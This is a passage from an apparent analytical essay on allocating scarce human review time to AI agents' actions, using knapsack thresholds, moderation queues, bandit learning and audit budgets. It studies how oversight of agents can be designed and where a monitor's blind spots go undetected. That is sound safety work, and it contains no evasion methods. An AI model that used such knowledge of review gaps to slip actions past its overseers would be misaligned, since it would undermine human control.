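The ranking matters only when time is short. In a 480-minute day, the reviewer can review all 20 of the $1,000 actions and all 80 of the $100 actions. With only 240 minutes, a reviewer who ranks by value completes 12 long reviews of $1,000 actions and prevents $12,000 of loss. A reviewer who ranks by value per minute first completes the 80 short reviews of $100 actions in 40 minutes, then uses the other 200 minutes for 10 long ones, and prevents $18,000 of loss.

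This ranking would be optimal if a reviewer could stop partway through a review and keep a proportional share of its value, because moving a minute to a review with a higher value per minute always increases the total. When reviews must be finished, the day can end with too little time left for the next one. The loss is at most the value of that review, so the ranking is nearly optimal when every review is short relative to the budget.

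A single long review can make ranking by loss prevented per minute produce a poor plan. Suppose an audit of a database migration takes all 240 minutes and prevents $24,000 of loss, or $100 a minute. The half-minute reviews prevent more per minute, so they come first, and after just one of them the audit no longer fits. The overseer ends the day with $18,000 of prevented loss instead of $24,000. Someone with hindsight can get at least half the value of the best possible plan by going down the ranking until a review doesn't fit, then choosing either that review or all the ones before it, whichever is worth more. This works because the two options together are worth at least as much as the best plan.

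An overseer who must decide on each action as it arrives can't make that comparison. The overseer faces the online knapsack problem, in which items of different values and sizes arrive one at a time and must fit into a fixed capacity. Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose, in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, point out that no strategy can guarantee a good result without further assumptions, because an item of modest value can fill the whole capacity, and the next may be worth nothing or vastly more.

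Knowing the distributions restores a guarantee. If the overseer sees each review's length before deciding, and a review may take anything up to the whole budget, Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy can guarantee

1/(3 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.319

of the benchmark. The best earlier result was 0.2. No policy can guarantee more against the slightly generous benchmark they use.

The policy gives every action that the benchmark would review the same 31.9% chance of a review, however long the review takes. The last action may need a review that takes the whole day, so on at least 31.9% of possible days the budget must still be unused when it arrives. The policy therefore does short reviews on the days when it has already used the most time, provided they still fit. When all reviews take equal time, the best policy instead favours days on which it has used the least.

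A time limit on reviews helps much more. Jiang and colleagues cite a result for the harder case in which the overseer learns a review's length only by doing it. If no review can take more than 1/*k* of the budget, the guarantee is 1 − 1/√*k*. With a 20-minute limit in a 480-minute day, *k* is 24 and the guarantee is about 0.80. Without a limit, no fixed share can be guaranteed in that case. But a reviewer who must stop after 20 minutes will miss more of what is hidden in a long script. An overseer can catch some of this by making the agent split the script into parts.

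For short reviews with a stable distribution, the natural policy is to apply the Budget-Ratio idea to a budget measured in minutes. *Budget Optimization for Sponsored Search* (2012) describes a rule by Lueker that sets the threshold so that expected spending uses the remaining budget evenly over the remaining time. With 240 minutes for 2,000 actions, the overseer has 0.12 minutes per arriving action. Reviewing all the $100 actions uses 0.02 of those minutes, leaving 0.1. Reviewing all the $1,000 actions would take 0.2, so the policy reviews every $100 action and half of the $1,000 ones.

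### A threshold that needs only bounds

Chakrabarty and colleagues designed a threshold for advertisers who must spend a budget without knowing what opportunities will come. It makes two assumptions. Each purchase is small compared with the budget, and the value per unit of cost always lies between a known lower bound *L* and a known upper bound *U*. For an overseer, the cost is review time. If *z* is the share of the day's minutes already used, the policy reviews an action when its value per minute is at least

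Ψ(*z*) = (*U*e/*L*)^*z* × (*L*/e)

The threshold starts below *L*, so at first the policy reviews everything of any value. It reaches *L* when the share of minutes used is 1/(1 + ln(*U*/*L*)), then rises exponentially to *U* just as the minutes run out.

If every review takes eight minutes, the three classes with nonzero value in the running example are worth $125, $12.50 and $1.25 a minute, so *U*/*L* is 100. The policy then works as follows.

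| Reviews already used | Lowest value reviewed | Actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | rises from $4 to $9 | all three classes |
| 11–35 | rises from $10.28 to $97 | $100 and $1,000 |
| 36–59 | rises from $106 to $911 | $1,000 only |

The guaranteed share of the hindsight benchmark is

1/(1 + ln(*U*/*L*))

which is about 18% when *U*/*L* is 100. To see why, suppose the policy ends the day having used a share *Z* of its minutes. The threshold never falls, so every action it let through was worth less than Ψ(*Z*) a minute. Actions that both the policy and the hindsight reviewer choose only bring the two totals closer, so at worst the hindsight reviewer earns Ψ(*Z*) on every minute of the budget. The policy's own reviews each earned at least the threshold at the time, and never less than *L*. Its total is therefore at least the area under the threshold curve up to *Z*, with *L* in place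 of the curve wherever the curve is lower. The exponential makes that area equal to Ψ(*Z*) divided by 1 + ln(*U*/*L*), whatever *Z* is.

No policy can do much better under the same assumptions. Chakrabarty and colleagues show that even a randomised policy can't guarantee more than 1/ln(*U*/*L*), or 22% here. Their proof uses a stream of increasingly valuable blocks that stops at a random point. Long reviews weaken the guarantee slightly. If the longest review takes a twelfth of the budget, the guaranteed share falls by a twelfth.

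The formula does not use the class frequencies, because the threshold sets aside minutes for every level of value in advance. The policy reserves another equal slice of the budget each time the value per minute grows by a factor of e, so the bounds *L* and *U* determine the number of slices. An overseer who sets *U* too low may have no time left when a more valuable action arrives, while setting *L* too low reserves less time for the actions that do come. Ignoring the least valuable actions can therefore raise the guarantee. If the overseer never reviews the $10 class, *U*/*L* drops to 10 and the guarantee rises to 30% of what remains of the benchmark, which loses at most 480 × 1.25 = $600.

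On its worst days, the policy obtains close to the 18%. If only $10 actions arrive, for example, it makes 11 reviews and leaves 49 unused. On an average day in the running example, it prevents about $22,250 of loss, which is 93% of the benchmark. It does about as well when all the $1,000 actions come in the last 100, because it still has 24 reviews that it couldn't spend on actions with less at stake. Reserving 20 reviews for each class guarantees more, but the exponential threshold's guarantee holds for every value between the bounds.

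This rule can leave budget unspent. In a simulation by Chakrabarty and colleagues, an advertiser with $1,000 stopped winning auctions about a fifth of the way through, ended with $425 unspent and earned about 40% of the hindsight profit. They then let the advertiser bid higher whenever the remaining money was enough to win every remaining auction at that price. This raised the result to more than 70%, and they prove that the modified rule never does worse than the original when there is a single advertising slot. On bids they collected for the keyword "auto insurance", the change raised results from about half of the hindsight total to about two thirds. An overseer can do the same by lowering the threshold late in the day, once the remaining minutes are enough to review all the actions likely to qualify.

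Past data is more useful than either version. Zhou and Naroditskiy built the threshold from historical data in *An Algorithm for Stochastic Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem and Keywords Bidding*, and reached about 99% of the hindsight optimum on a real bidding dataset. The exponential threshold is therefore best suited to the first days after a change, when the overseer trusts the range of values but has no log that resembles the new stream.

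### Holding, batching and undoing

All of these policies decide whether to review each action as it arrives. An advertiser has to decide immediately because the auction closes at once, but an approval gate can often hold an action for a while, and some actions can run first and be undone later.

In the earlier example of a day with four actions and two reviews, the values might arrive in the order $100, $100, $1,000, $1,000. The optimal online policy reviews the first and third actions, for a total of $1,100, and has no review left for the fourth. If the gate holds all four actions until the last has arrived, the overseer can sort them and review the two most valuable, for $2,000. Averaged over all possible streams, holding raises the total from $488 to $519, which is the hindsight benchmark. Sorting also works without a threshold and without knowing the distribution of values, and the result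 doesn't depend on the order of arrival.

A whole day is too long to hold most actions, so an overseer might release them in hourly batches. In the running example, each batch would have about 250 actions and seven or eight reviews. If the valuable actions are spread evenly, this prevents about $23,900 of loss a day, only about $100 more than the Budget-Ratio policy. But each of the 2,000 actions waits half an hour on average, for a total of 1,000 hours of delay a day. If an hour of delay costs the agent's user $20, the total is $20,000 a day. Holding only the top two classes cuts this to $1,000, still ten times the gain. When the stream is stable, a good threshold already leaves so little regret that holding actions isn't worthwhile.

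Batching can also help because similar actions are quicker to review together. Suppose a reviewer needs eight minutes to understand the first of ten near-identical commands and one minute for each of the others. The batch takes 17 minutes, while reviewing the commands separately would take 80. If each review is worth $100, batching raises the value per minute from $12.50 to about $59.

Holding actions also helps when many that need review arrive close together. If the 2,000 actions arrive evenly over eight hours, the release window covering the last 100 lasts 24 minutes, enough for one reviewer to finish three reviews. A budget of 60 reviews allows 20 of them in any 24 minutes, but the reviewer can't use idle time from the morning to do them. Unless other reviewers step in, the gate must hold the other 17 of the $1,000 actions or let them through unchecked.

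Reviewing all 20 actions takes 160 minutes. Actions wait a little over an hour on average, and the delays cost about $430 in total, but the 17 extra reviews prevent $17,000 of loss. The last review ends more than two hours after the window closes, so the organisation needs a reviewer whose shift runs later, or agents that can wait until morning.

If an action can be undone, a reviewer can also check it after it happens. For example, an agent can edit files on a separate branch immediately, and a reviewer can discard the edits that evening. A late review prevents only the harm that has not yet happened. If a bad configuration does its damage evenly over 24 hours, a review after two hours can still prevent about 92% of it. If an agent leaks a password, a late review may prevent almost none of the harm.

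Irreversible actions can't be corrected after they run, so any waiting has to happen first. Some of them can't wait, such as a payment with a deadline or a command to stop a failing server. The decision whether to review these is still immediate and final, so the overseer needs the online thresholds. An organisation can shrink this group by changing its tools, for instance by making a delete command move files to a folder that empties after a week.

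Waiting can also reveal whether a review is needed. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a social media platform where, each period, one text post and one video arrive and a reviewer can check one post. An unreviewed text post has a holding cost of 2 in each of five periods. An unreviewed video has a holding cost of 3 in its first period. Half of the videos then spread widely and have a holding cost of 6 in each of four more periods, while the other half have no further cost.

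Two standard rules rank posts by current harm or by expected remaining harm. Under either rule, the reviewer checks every new video and none of the texts, which results in 10 units of harm per period. A better rule is to let each video wait one period and review it only if it spreads. Each video then causes 3 units of harm, but the reviewer is free to check a text in half of the periods, so the average total falls to 8 units per period.

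Their general method puts a price γ on reviewer time. The cost of a post in state *i* is then

*V*(*i*) = min{ γ, *c*(*i*) + expected *V* of the next state }

where *c*(*i*) is the cost of waiting one more period. The second term is the post's priority, and the reviewers take the posts with the highest. Because a review remains possible later, no future state counts for more than γ, so a small chance of enormous spread doesn't dominate the ranking. In simulations with the view histories of real YouTube videos and synthetic violation probabilities, a simplified version needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing rules to prevent the same number of harmful views. For an agent, the new information might be a test result. If an automated test will show in ten minutes whether a deployment works, waiting for it may save a 20-minute review.

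### Admission to a queue

When actions can wait, the overseer has to decide which ones to admit to the queue and which one the reviewer takes next. Content moderation platforms have made both decisions for years. A queueing model of content moderation, built around an algorithm called BACID (Balanced Admission for Classification, Idiosyncrasy and Delay), is the closest existing match to human review of agent actions.

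In the model, posts of several types arrive over time. A post of type *k* stays relevant for a lifetime of ℓ periods. Its harm per period is unknown until a human reviews it, and it is negative if the post does good. The platform makes three decisions:

1. Classification: it keeps or removes the new post, according to whether posts of that type are harmful on average.
2. Admission: it decides whether the post joins the review queue.
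3. Scheduling: it chooses which waiting post the next free reviewer checks. The reviewer always judges correctly and reverses the first decision if it was wrong.

An unreviewed post loses an average of *r* per period, because the platform will have misjudged some posts of its type. Over a full lifetime this comes to *r*ℓ, which is the loss that an immediate review would avoid. Admitting the post also makes the posts behind it wait longer, and each of those may be doing damage in the meantime. BACID admits the post if

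β × *r* × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

Here the parameter β sets the balance. To schedule reviews, the algorithm multiplies each type's queue length by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, then takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

The queue length serves the same purpose as the shadow price in pacing. It grows with each admission and shrinks with each completed review, so the standard for admission rises when reviewers fall behind, and no forecast is needed. A larger β admits more posts, which reduces the loss from unreviewed posts but lengthens the queue. With *K* types, setting β to 1/√(*K*ℓ), where ℓ is the longest lifetime, balances this loss against the queue length.

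Suppose all posts are of one type, with a lifetime of 400 periods. One post arrives in each period, and a reviewer finishes a review every two periods on average. Half of the posts are harmful, and misjudging a post causes a loss of 1 per period, so *r* is 0.5 and a review avoids a loss of up to 200. Then β is 1/20, and BACID admits a post when ten or fewer are waiting.

| Policy | Average loss per period |
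|---|---|
| No human review | 200 |
| Every post joins the queue | approaches 200 |
| BACID | about 105 |
| Benchmark with no waiting | 100 |

Sending every post to a human eventually works as badly as sending none, because the queue grows by one post every two periods. After about 800 periods, each post reaches a reviewer only when its lifetime is over. BACID reviews just as many posts, but each one waits only about 20 periods.

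The general bounds follow the same pattern. Reviewing nothing can have an average regret of at least *r*ℓ/2 per period, and admitting everything at least *r*ℓ/6, so both can grow in proportion to the lifetime ℓ. BACID's regret grows only with √ℓ for a fixed number of types, and no deterministic policy with a fixed rule can improve on that rate. The benchmark must match admissions to reviewer capacity within short windows. If it may shift work across longer windows, BACID's regret bound grows in proportion to their length.

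A simulation of 500,000 periods alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two reviewers for 1,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. Regret generally grew in proportion to the lifetime under fixed rules, and also under a rule that adjusted admissions to the scheduled staffing but ignored the actual queue.

### When optimism never looks

BACID needs to know how harmful each type is on average. If the platform must learn this from its own reviews, a common approach is to use an optimistic estimate, meaning the highest value the data still allows. Types with few reviews then look worth reviewing, so the policy reviews them and learns how harmful they are. This usually works for bandits with knapsacks, but it can fail completely in a review queue.

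The failure can occur with only two types of post. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but videos have a much shorter lifetime, so even the most optimistic estimate makes a video worth less to review than a text. The text queue is always longer, so the scheduling rule always picks a text. With probability close to 1, no human ever reviews a video. The platform then has no data on videos, estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them all up. The optimistic estimate includes only what a review gains on the post itself, and omits the benefit of correcting the decision on every later video, which a single label would have done.

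The remedy is a second queue with room for one post. When this queue is empty, it takes the next post of any type that the data can't yet show to be harmful or harmless on average. Reviewers always take the post in this queue first. The number of extra reviews needed to reach a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods. Over a long enough run, the regret returns to order √ℓ. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the purely optimistic version never reviewed a video, while the version with the second queue soon identified videos as harmful. Another variant shares information between similar types, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of types grows.

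An overseer can make the same mistake with a new tool. If the monitor rates the tool's actions as low-risk and reviewers are always busy with shell commands, nobody will learn whether the rating is right. The overseer should therefore reserve a few places in the queue for kinds of action that humans have rarely checked, even when the estimated value of each review is small.

### From posts to held actions

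An action that runs before review and can be undone is like a post, because it may do damage until someone reviews it. BACID's rule applies almost unchanged if we replace the post's lifetime with the time during which undoing the action still helps.

A held action does no damage while it waits, but the delay costs the user, and that cost has little to do with the action's risk. Gocmen and colleagues cite a classical result that, when delay costs grow steadily with time, the best order ranks jobs by their hourly cost of delay divided by the time they take, highest first. Suppose a held deployment costs $200 an hour and needs a four-minute review, while a held research script costs $10 an hour and needs a 20-minute review. Reviewing the script first delays the deployment at a cost of $67, while reviewing the deployment first delays the script at a cost of 67 cents. The deployment should go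 first even if the script is ten times as dangerous, since neither can run before its review. If the gate releases actions automatically after an hour, the order must also account for the loss each review would prevent.

Risk still determines which actions to hold. In the running example, an overseer could hold an action for review if 0.03 times its value in dollars is at least the number of actions already on hold. This policy holds a $10 action only when nothing else is on hold, a $100 action when at most three others are, and a $1,000 action when at most 30 are. If review times vary randomly around eight minutes, the policy prevents about $23,600 of loss on an average day. Three or four actions are on hold at any time, and the delays cost about $560 a day. During a release window, all 20 of the $1,000 actions can join the queue because their limit is high.

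Without such a limit, the queue can grow indefinitely. Reviewing every $100 and $1,000 action takes 800 minutes a day, and the reviewer has 480. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies a threshold for sending cases to humans that responds to the queue's length and to drift in the AI's reliability. When reliability drops, the threshold falls and the extra cases wait in the queue for a time. If arrivals and drift are too high in combination, no policy can maintain the safety standard and keep the queue finite. The overseer then needs more reviewers or fewer agent actions.

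Unlike posts, which keep arriving however long the queue is, agent actions arrive more slowly as the queue grows, because an agent waiting for approval usually can't take its next step. But each delay also does more harm, because it holds up the rest of the task. Long waits also make approvals less reliable. A command that was safe when proposed may run an hour later on files that another agent has since changed, so the gate should check that nothing relevant has changed before it releases the action.

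The classification step in the moderation model adds to the basic review problem the option of blocking an action without reviewing it. In the running example, letting a $1,000 action through has an expected loss of 0.01 × 125,000 = $1,250, and reviewing it reduces this to $250. Suppose blocking a harmless action costs the user $300. Blocking the $1,000 action then has an expected loss of about $297, so reviewing it is worth only $47 instead of $1,000, and the reviewer's time is better spent on a $100 action that would be too costly to block. If blocking a harmless action costs $2,000, the review is worth the full $1,000 again. An overseer who can block actions by default should therefore value a review by comparing it with blocking the action or letting it through, whichever has the lower expected loss.

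## Learning what reviews are worth while spending them

Most of the policies described so far treat the value of a review as known. An overseer without records of harm rates and catch rates has to learn them mainly from reviews, and each review used for learning leaves one fewer for actions that already look dangerous.

### Selective feedback

A review shows whether an action was harmful, at least in the reviewer's judgement. The overseer usually learns nothing about an action that the policy lets through without review, which is called selective feedback. Someone will notice a deleted database even without a review, but a leaked password may never be discovered, so an overseer who learns only from incidents will overrate the harms that are easy to notice.

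Reviewing actions at random avoids this bias but is a very slow way to learn. On average, only 0.32 of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful, so 60 random reviews a day will include a harmful action about once every 104 days.

If reviewers see only high-scoring actions, they learn about those scores faster but never find out when a low score is wrong. Suppose a new tool takes 40 actions a day that the monitor puts in the bottom class, but 2% of them are harmful. Reviewing one of them would be worth 0.02 × 125,000 × 0.8 = $2,000, twice as much as reviewing a top-class action. Reviewers never see the tool's actions under this policy, so it can run for years without producing any evidence against the score.

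The overseer could set aside three reviews a day to look for such mistakes. Reviewing random actions from the bottom class would take about 780 working days on average, or more than three years, to catch the tool's first harmful action, while reviewing only the new tool's actions would take about 21. Either way the cost is about $300 a day, because the three reviews would otherwise go to $100 actions. Once the overseer knows about the tool, reviewing all 40 of its actions prevents $80,000 of loss a day. Exploratory reviews therefore work much better when they are spread over kinds of action instead of single actions. This is also why the moderation algorithm in the previous section kept a separate queue for types with little data.

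### Bandits with knapsacks

Bandits with knapsacks is the standard model for learning on a budget. In each of *T* rounds, the decision maker picks one of *K* options, called arms, then observes only that arm's reward and how much of each resource it used. Play stops after round *T* or when some resource runs out. In the stochastic version, each arm's results come from a fixed but unknown distribution.

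This plain version suits reviews badly if its two arms are "review" and "let through", because the decision maker would choose between them without looking at the action. The best fixed mixture would review 3% of actions at random, for $960 a day. In the contextual version, the overseer sees a context, such as the action's class or the tool involved, before choosing an arm. A policy is then a rule that assigns an arm to every context, and the benchmark is the best total that someone who knows all the distributions could get from a given set of policies. With four classes there are 16 policies, one for each set of classes to review. Mixing two of them gives the familiar rule of reviewing every $1,000 action and half of the $100 ones.

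A simplified algorithm for reviews works as follows.

1. For each class, set the estimated value of a review to the highest value that the results so far leave plausible.
2. Keep a price on reviews and adjust it after every action, as in pacing.
3. Review an arriving action if the optimistic value of its class is above the price.
4. After each review, record the loss prevented and recompute the estimate for that class.
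5. Stop reviewing when the budget is gone.

As in the moderation queue, optimistic estimates lead the policy to try classes with few reviews. If reviewing a class is worth little, each harmless result lowers its estimate until it falls below the threshold for review. An algorithm that Agrawal and Devanur published in 2014 also plans with slightly less than the true budget, so that a run of bad luck doesn't use it up early.

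Rare harms make step 4 slow. If *m* reviews of a class stop no harm, we can be 95% confident that a review of that class stops harm less than about 3/*m* of the time. The optimistic value is then 3/*m* × $125,000. Until the first catch, this value depends only on the number of reviews, so the algorithm reviews about 15 actions a day from each of the four classes and prevents about $16,650 of loss a day. It catches a harmful top-class action within about two weeks and soon reviews that whole class. But lowering the bottom class's optimistic value to $100 takes 3,750 reviews that find no harm. With 40 reviews a day shared among the three lower classes, that takes about 280 working days, during which the algorithm prevents roughly $2,500 less loss a day than the benchmark. An overseer can shorten this period by starting from the monitor's own estimates, at the risk of trusting a wrong score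 for longer.

### What the regret bounds promise

For the plain version, *Bandits with Knapsacks* proves that regret can be kept to the order of

√(*K* × OPT) + OPT × √(*K*/*B*)

where OPT is the benchmark and *B* the budget. No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. For the contextual version with a set of *N* policies, the standard bound is of order

(1 + OPT/*B*) × √(*KT* ln *N*)

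Both formulas express rewards in units of the largest possible reward. Here that is $125,000, the loss from one harmful action, so the daily benchmark of $24,000 is only 0.192 units.

The plain bound also applies to the review problem if each of the 16 policies counts as an arm. In each round, the algorithm picks a policy and applies it to the arriving action. The table assumes that all the hidden factors equal 1 and that a year has 250 working days.

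| | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $24,000 | $6 million |
| Contextual bound on regret | $13.2 million | $209 million |
| Plain bound with 16 policies as arms | $231,000 | $3.7 million |

The contextual bound exceeds the benchmark for both a day and a year, so it is uninformative over either period. It would become informative after about 1,200 years, because it grows with the number of actions, as if any of them might be worth $125,000. The plain bound grows with the value actually available, which is small when harms are rare, and it becomes informative after about 93 working days. That figure is optimistic, because the hidden factors are unlikely to be as small as 1. If together they came to 5, it would take about nine years.

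The number of policies matters more than the choice of algorithm. If the monitor used ten classes, an overseer could choose among 1,024 sets of classes to review, and the plain bound would become informative only after about 24 years. An overseer who trusts the monitor's ranking needs to consider only the 11 policies of reviewing everything above some cut-off, which shortens the wait to about 64 days. But an overseer limited to those 11 policies could not find the mistake about the new tool.

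### When values can change arbitrarily

Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, drop the fixed distributions and let an adversary choose every reward and how much of the budget each arm uses. Their benchmark is the best fixed mixture of arms, which keeps the same probabilities from start to finish. They show that the best changing policy is too demanding a benchmark, since an algorithm can be limited to as little as *B*²/*T* of that policy's reward, or 5% with *B* = 10 reviews for *T* = 2,000 actions. The single best arm is too easy a benchmark to be interesting, because picking one arm at random and keeping it is already about the best anyone can do.

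In the earlier spend-or-save dilemma, no algorithm can guarantee that it will do as well as even the fixed mixture. The overseer has 60 reviews to divide between 60 morning actions worth $500 each and 60 afternoon actions worth either $1,000 each or nothing.

- If the afternoon is valuable, the best fixed mixture reviews half of all actions and collects $45,000.
- If it isn't, the best fixed mixture reviews everything from the start and collects $30,000.

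An overseer who uses 48 reviews in the morning collects $36,000 if the afternoon is valuable and $24,000 if it is worthless, which is 80% of the benchmark each time. Using more in the morning lowers the share on valuable afternoons, and using fewer lowers it on worthless ones, so no algorithm can guarantee more than 80%.

Immorlica and colleagues extend this idea to many stages and prove that the guaranteed share must fall in proportion to 1/log *T*, a rate their algorithm matches. The algorithm runs two learning programs against each other. One picks an arm, and the other picks a resource and penalizes its use, so resources that the first program overuses are penalized more heavily. In the stochastic version, the penalty for using a resource is proportional to *T*/*B*. In the adversarial version, the right penalty is unknown, so the algorithm draws it at random from a list of roughly log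 *T* entries, each a fixed multiple of the one before. One entry is close to right, and the algorithm does well when it draws that one.

For a single resource and 2,000 actions, the published guarantee is at most about 3% of the benchmark, minus a regret term far larger than the benchmark. Squaring the number of actions halves that percentage. Reserving 20 reviews for each of three classes guarantees a third of a stronger benchmark, but only because the overseer in that setting already knows what each class is worth.

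### Fixing the error instead of the budget

Some organisations may care less about using exactly 60 reviews than about catching most of the cases where a review would help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies that problem. An agent first produces an output alone, then either keeps it or seeks support, which may be a person's advice, more evidence or a database query. Support helps if it makes the output materially better. The missed-support error is the share of cases where support would have helped but the agent kept its original output. The goal is to seek support as rarely as possible while keeping that error at or below a chosen level.

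In this framework, the value of support is the probability that it would help, given the task and the agent's first output. The optimal policy requests support when that value is above a threshold and, if necessary, chooses at random when the value equals the threshold. The proof treats the problem as reducing the missed-support error to an acceptable level with as few requests as possible. Each request reduces the error in proportion to the value of the case, so the policy should start with the most valuable cases and stop as soon as the error is low enough.

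In the running example, a review helps if it stops a harmful action, and reviewing everything would stop 0.256 harmful actions a day. The theorem gives the smallest number of reviews needed for each level of error.

| Allowed missed-support error | Reviews needed a day |
|---|---|
| 37.5% | 20 |
| 25% | 60 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 5% | 340 |

Unlike a fixed budget, this policy starts from a target error and uses as many reviews as it needs to reach it. Both approaches rank actions the same way when all harms are equally severe. But an overseer who has only one reviewer and sets a 10% error target will get a rule that requires three.

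The true value of support is rarely known, so the online algorithm puts a threshold on a score that estimates it. It always seeks support if the score reaches the threshold. Below the threshold it still does so with a small probability μ, because otherwise it would never learn about the cases it lets go. Whenever support turns out to have helped, the algorithm moves the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold − (η/*p*) × [(1 − *p*) × *b* − α]

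Here *p* is its probability of seeking support, α is the target error, η is the step size, and *b* is 1 if the score was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Requests that didn't help don't change the threshold.

With α and μ both at 0.1 and η at 0.01, a helpful request that scores above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.001, and one that scores below lowers it by 0.08. The downward step is so large partly because the algorithm checks only one in ten low-scoring cases, so it counts each helpful one it finds as ten. Upward and downward steps balance when the algorithm misses 10% of the helpful cases. The algorithm can also improve the score as it runs, by adjusting it slightly towards what each request revealed. A bad score leads to more requests but doesn't break the error guarantee.

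Kiyani and colleagues prove that guarantee without assuming anything about how cases arise. After *N* helpful cases, the error exceeds its target by at most an amount whose main term is

√(8 ln(4/δ) / (μ*N*))

with probability 1 − δ. For rare harms this is too weak to use. The running example has about 64 helpful cases a year, so with μ at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the term after a year is 2.3, when an error can't exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 550 years. Checking a tenth of the low-scoring actions would also need nearly 200 reviews a day.

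The experiments covered tasks where support helps far more often. Three language models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini) diagnosed patients, answered questions about tables, planned household chores and solved competition mathematics problems. The baseline let each model decide when to seek support. These are the baseline's figures for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Task | Support would help | Model sought support | Missed-support error |
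|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Questions about tables | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% |
| Household planning | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% |
| Mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% |

In mathematics, the model asked for help in about two-thirds of cases, though help would have changed the result in only one case out of 24, and it failed to ask in a seventh of the cases where help would have mattered. Kiyani and colleagues set their algorithm's target to the baseline's error and compared how often each sought support. The algorithm's error converged towards its target in all 12 combinations of model and task. With scores learned from a numerical representation of the task's text, it sought support less often than the baseline in all 12. With scores that started from the model's stated confidence and learned a correction, it did so in 11. Stated confidence alone was unreliable, and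 for Qwen on the table questions it led to considerably more requests than the baseline made.

Support sometimes made correct diagnoses wrong. It corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses, but accuracy still fell from 37.4% without support to 36.9% with it, so support must have made about 11% of the diagnoses wrong. The missed-support error doesn't count those cases. In reviews of agent actions, the equivalent is a reviewer who blocks harmless work.

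The results show that a separate rule can judge the need for help better than the model does, but the experiments differ from human oversight in two ways. The help came from datasets, which supplied the patient's findings and the resident's instructions, and from a stronger language model, which acted as the mathematics tutor. Help was also useful far more often, in 4% to 61% of cases, whereas a review would help in about 0.013% of cases in the running example.

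An overseer with a fixed budget can still use random checks. For example, the overseer could spend 54 of the 60 daily reviews on actions above a paced threshold and the other six on random actions below it. This costs about $570 a day, or 2.4% of the benchmark, and gives every action some chance of a review. The random checks also help the overseer estimate later how many harms the policy missed.

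### Buying verdicts on a hard budget

A human verdict can also serve purely as a measurement, as when a reviewer audits an action that has already run. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) analyses a learner that acts in each of *T* rounds and can choose to see the true outcome in only *B* of them. After each action it first sees a surrogate, an imperfect sign of the outcome that doesn't count against *B*. For example, an overseer might choose a permission setting for each task, look at the automated test results, and then decide whether to order an audit.

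Auditing only *B* of *T* tasks multiplies the order of their algorithm's regret by at most 1 + √(*T*/*B*), compared with seeing every outcome. With 60 audits for 2,000 tasks, the multiplier is 6.8. Lee and Kosorok also prove that regret must grow with √(*T*/*B*) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving this penalty takes four times as many audits.

The algorithm audits more often where the candidate policies disagree, because an outcome can't help choose between policies that would have done the same thing. It also audits more often where the surrogate leaves the outcome more uncertain. For example, if all the tests passed on a task that touched no live data, an audit will probably add little, even if the policies disagree about such tasks.

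Looking at the surrogate before deciding whether to audit a task can greatly reduce regret. In one construction, the overseer must find out which of two settings is better, and only a few tasks reveal this when audited. Each task's log shows whether it is one of those tasks, but not which setting is better. An overseer who reads logs first needs to audit only one such task. If one task in 120 is informative, an overseer who assigns 60 audits without reading the logs has at least an even chance of learning nothing from them. This overseer's worst-case regret over 2,000 tasks is more than eight times that of the overseer who reads logs first.

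In a simulation with 100,000 rounds and a 3% budget, the full algorithm had much lower regret than versions that ignored either policy disagreement or remaining uncertainty. A second test used records of people watching short videos. The surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the share of the video watched. Using the surrogate to decide where to spend the budget helped most clearly when the budget was 4% to 8%, which is above the running example's 3%. At 2% it made little difference, because the algorithm had spent most of the budget on getting started.

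Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a budget of human labels among many tasks in order to correct an AI's estimates. If the overseer knew how unreliable the AI was on each task, the best number of labels for a task would be proportional to

√(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

The remaining variance is the part that the AI's prediction does not explain. The policy estimates it while spending the budget, giving each new label to the task where it might plausibly reduce error most per unit of cost. In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the policy's planned error was 3.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. It matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions, where the tasks differed less, it saved at most 4.5% of the labels.

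Labels placed for measurement don't go where they would prevent the most loss. To estimate the total number of harmful actions in the running example, the square-root rule would put about 14 of the 60 reviews on the top class, 18 on the $100 class and 28 on the $10 class. If done before the actions run, those reviews would prevent about $16,100 of loss, two-thirds of the benchmark. The rule would also give the bottom class no reviews, but only because the example assumes that this class's rate of harm is known to be almost zero, and a new tool can make that assumption false.

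### Greece's border tests

The largest working example of this kind of learning comes from public health. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders with far fewer COVID-19 tests than travellers. From August to the end of October, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a daily cycle:

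1. Each household sent in a form with its country and region of origin, ages and genders at least 24 hours before arrival.
2. Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country, and estimated the infection rate of each type from about two weeks of recent results.
3. It gave most tests to the types with the highest estimated rates and some to types whose rates were uncertain.
4. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

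The exploratory tests in step 3 addressed the problem of selective feedback. Without them, Eva would soon have had no recent data on types with moderate rates, and nobody would have noticed if any of those rates had suddenly risen.

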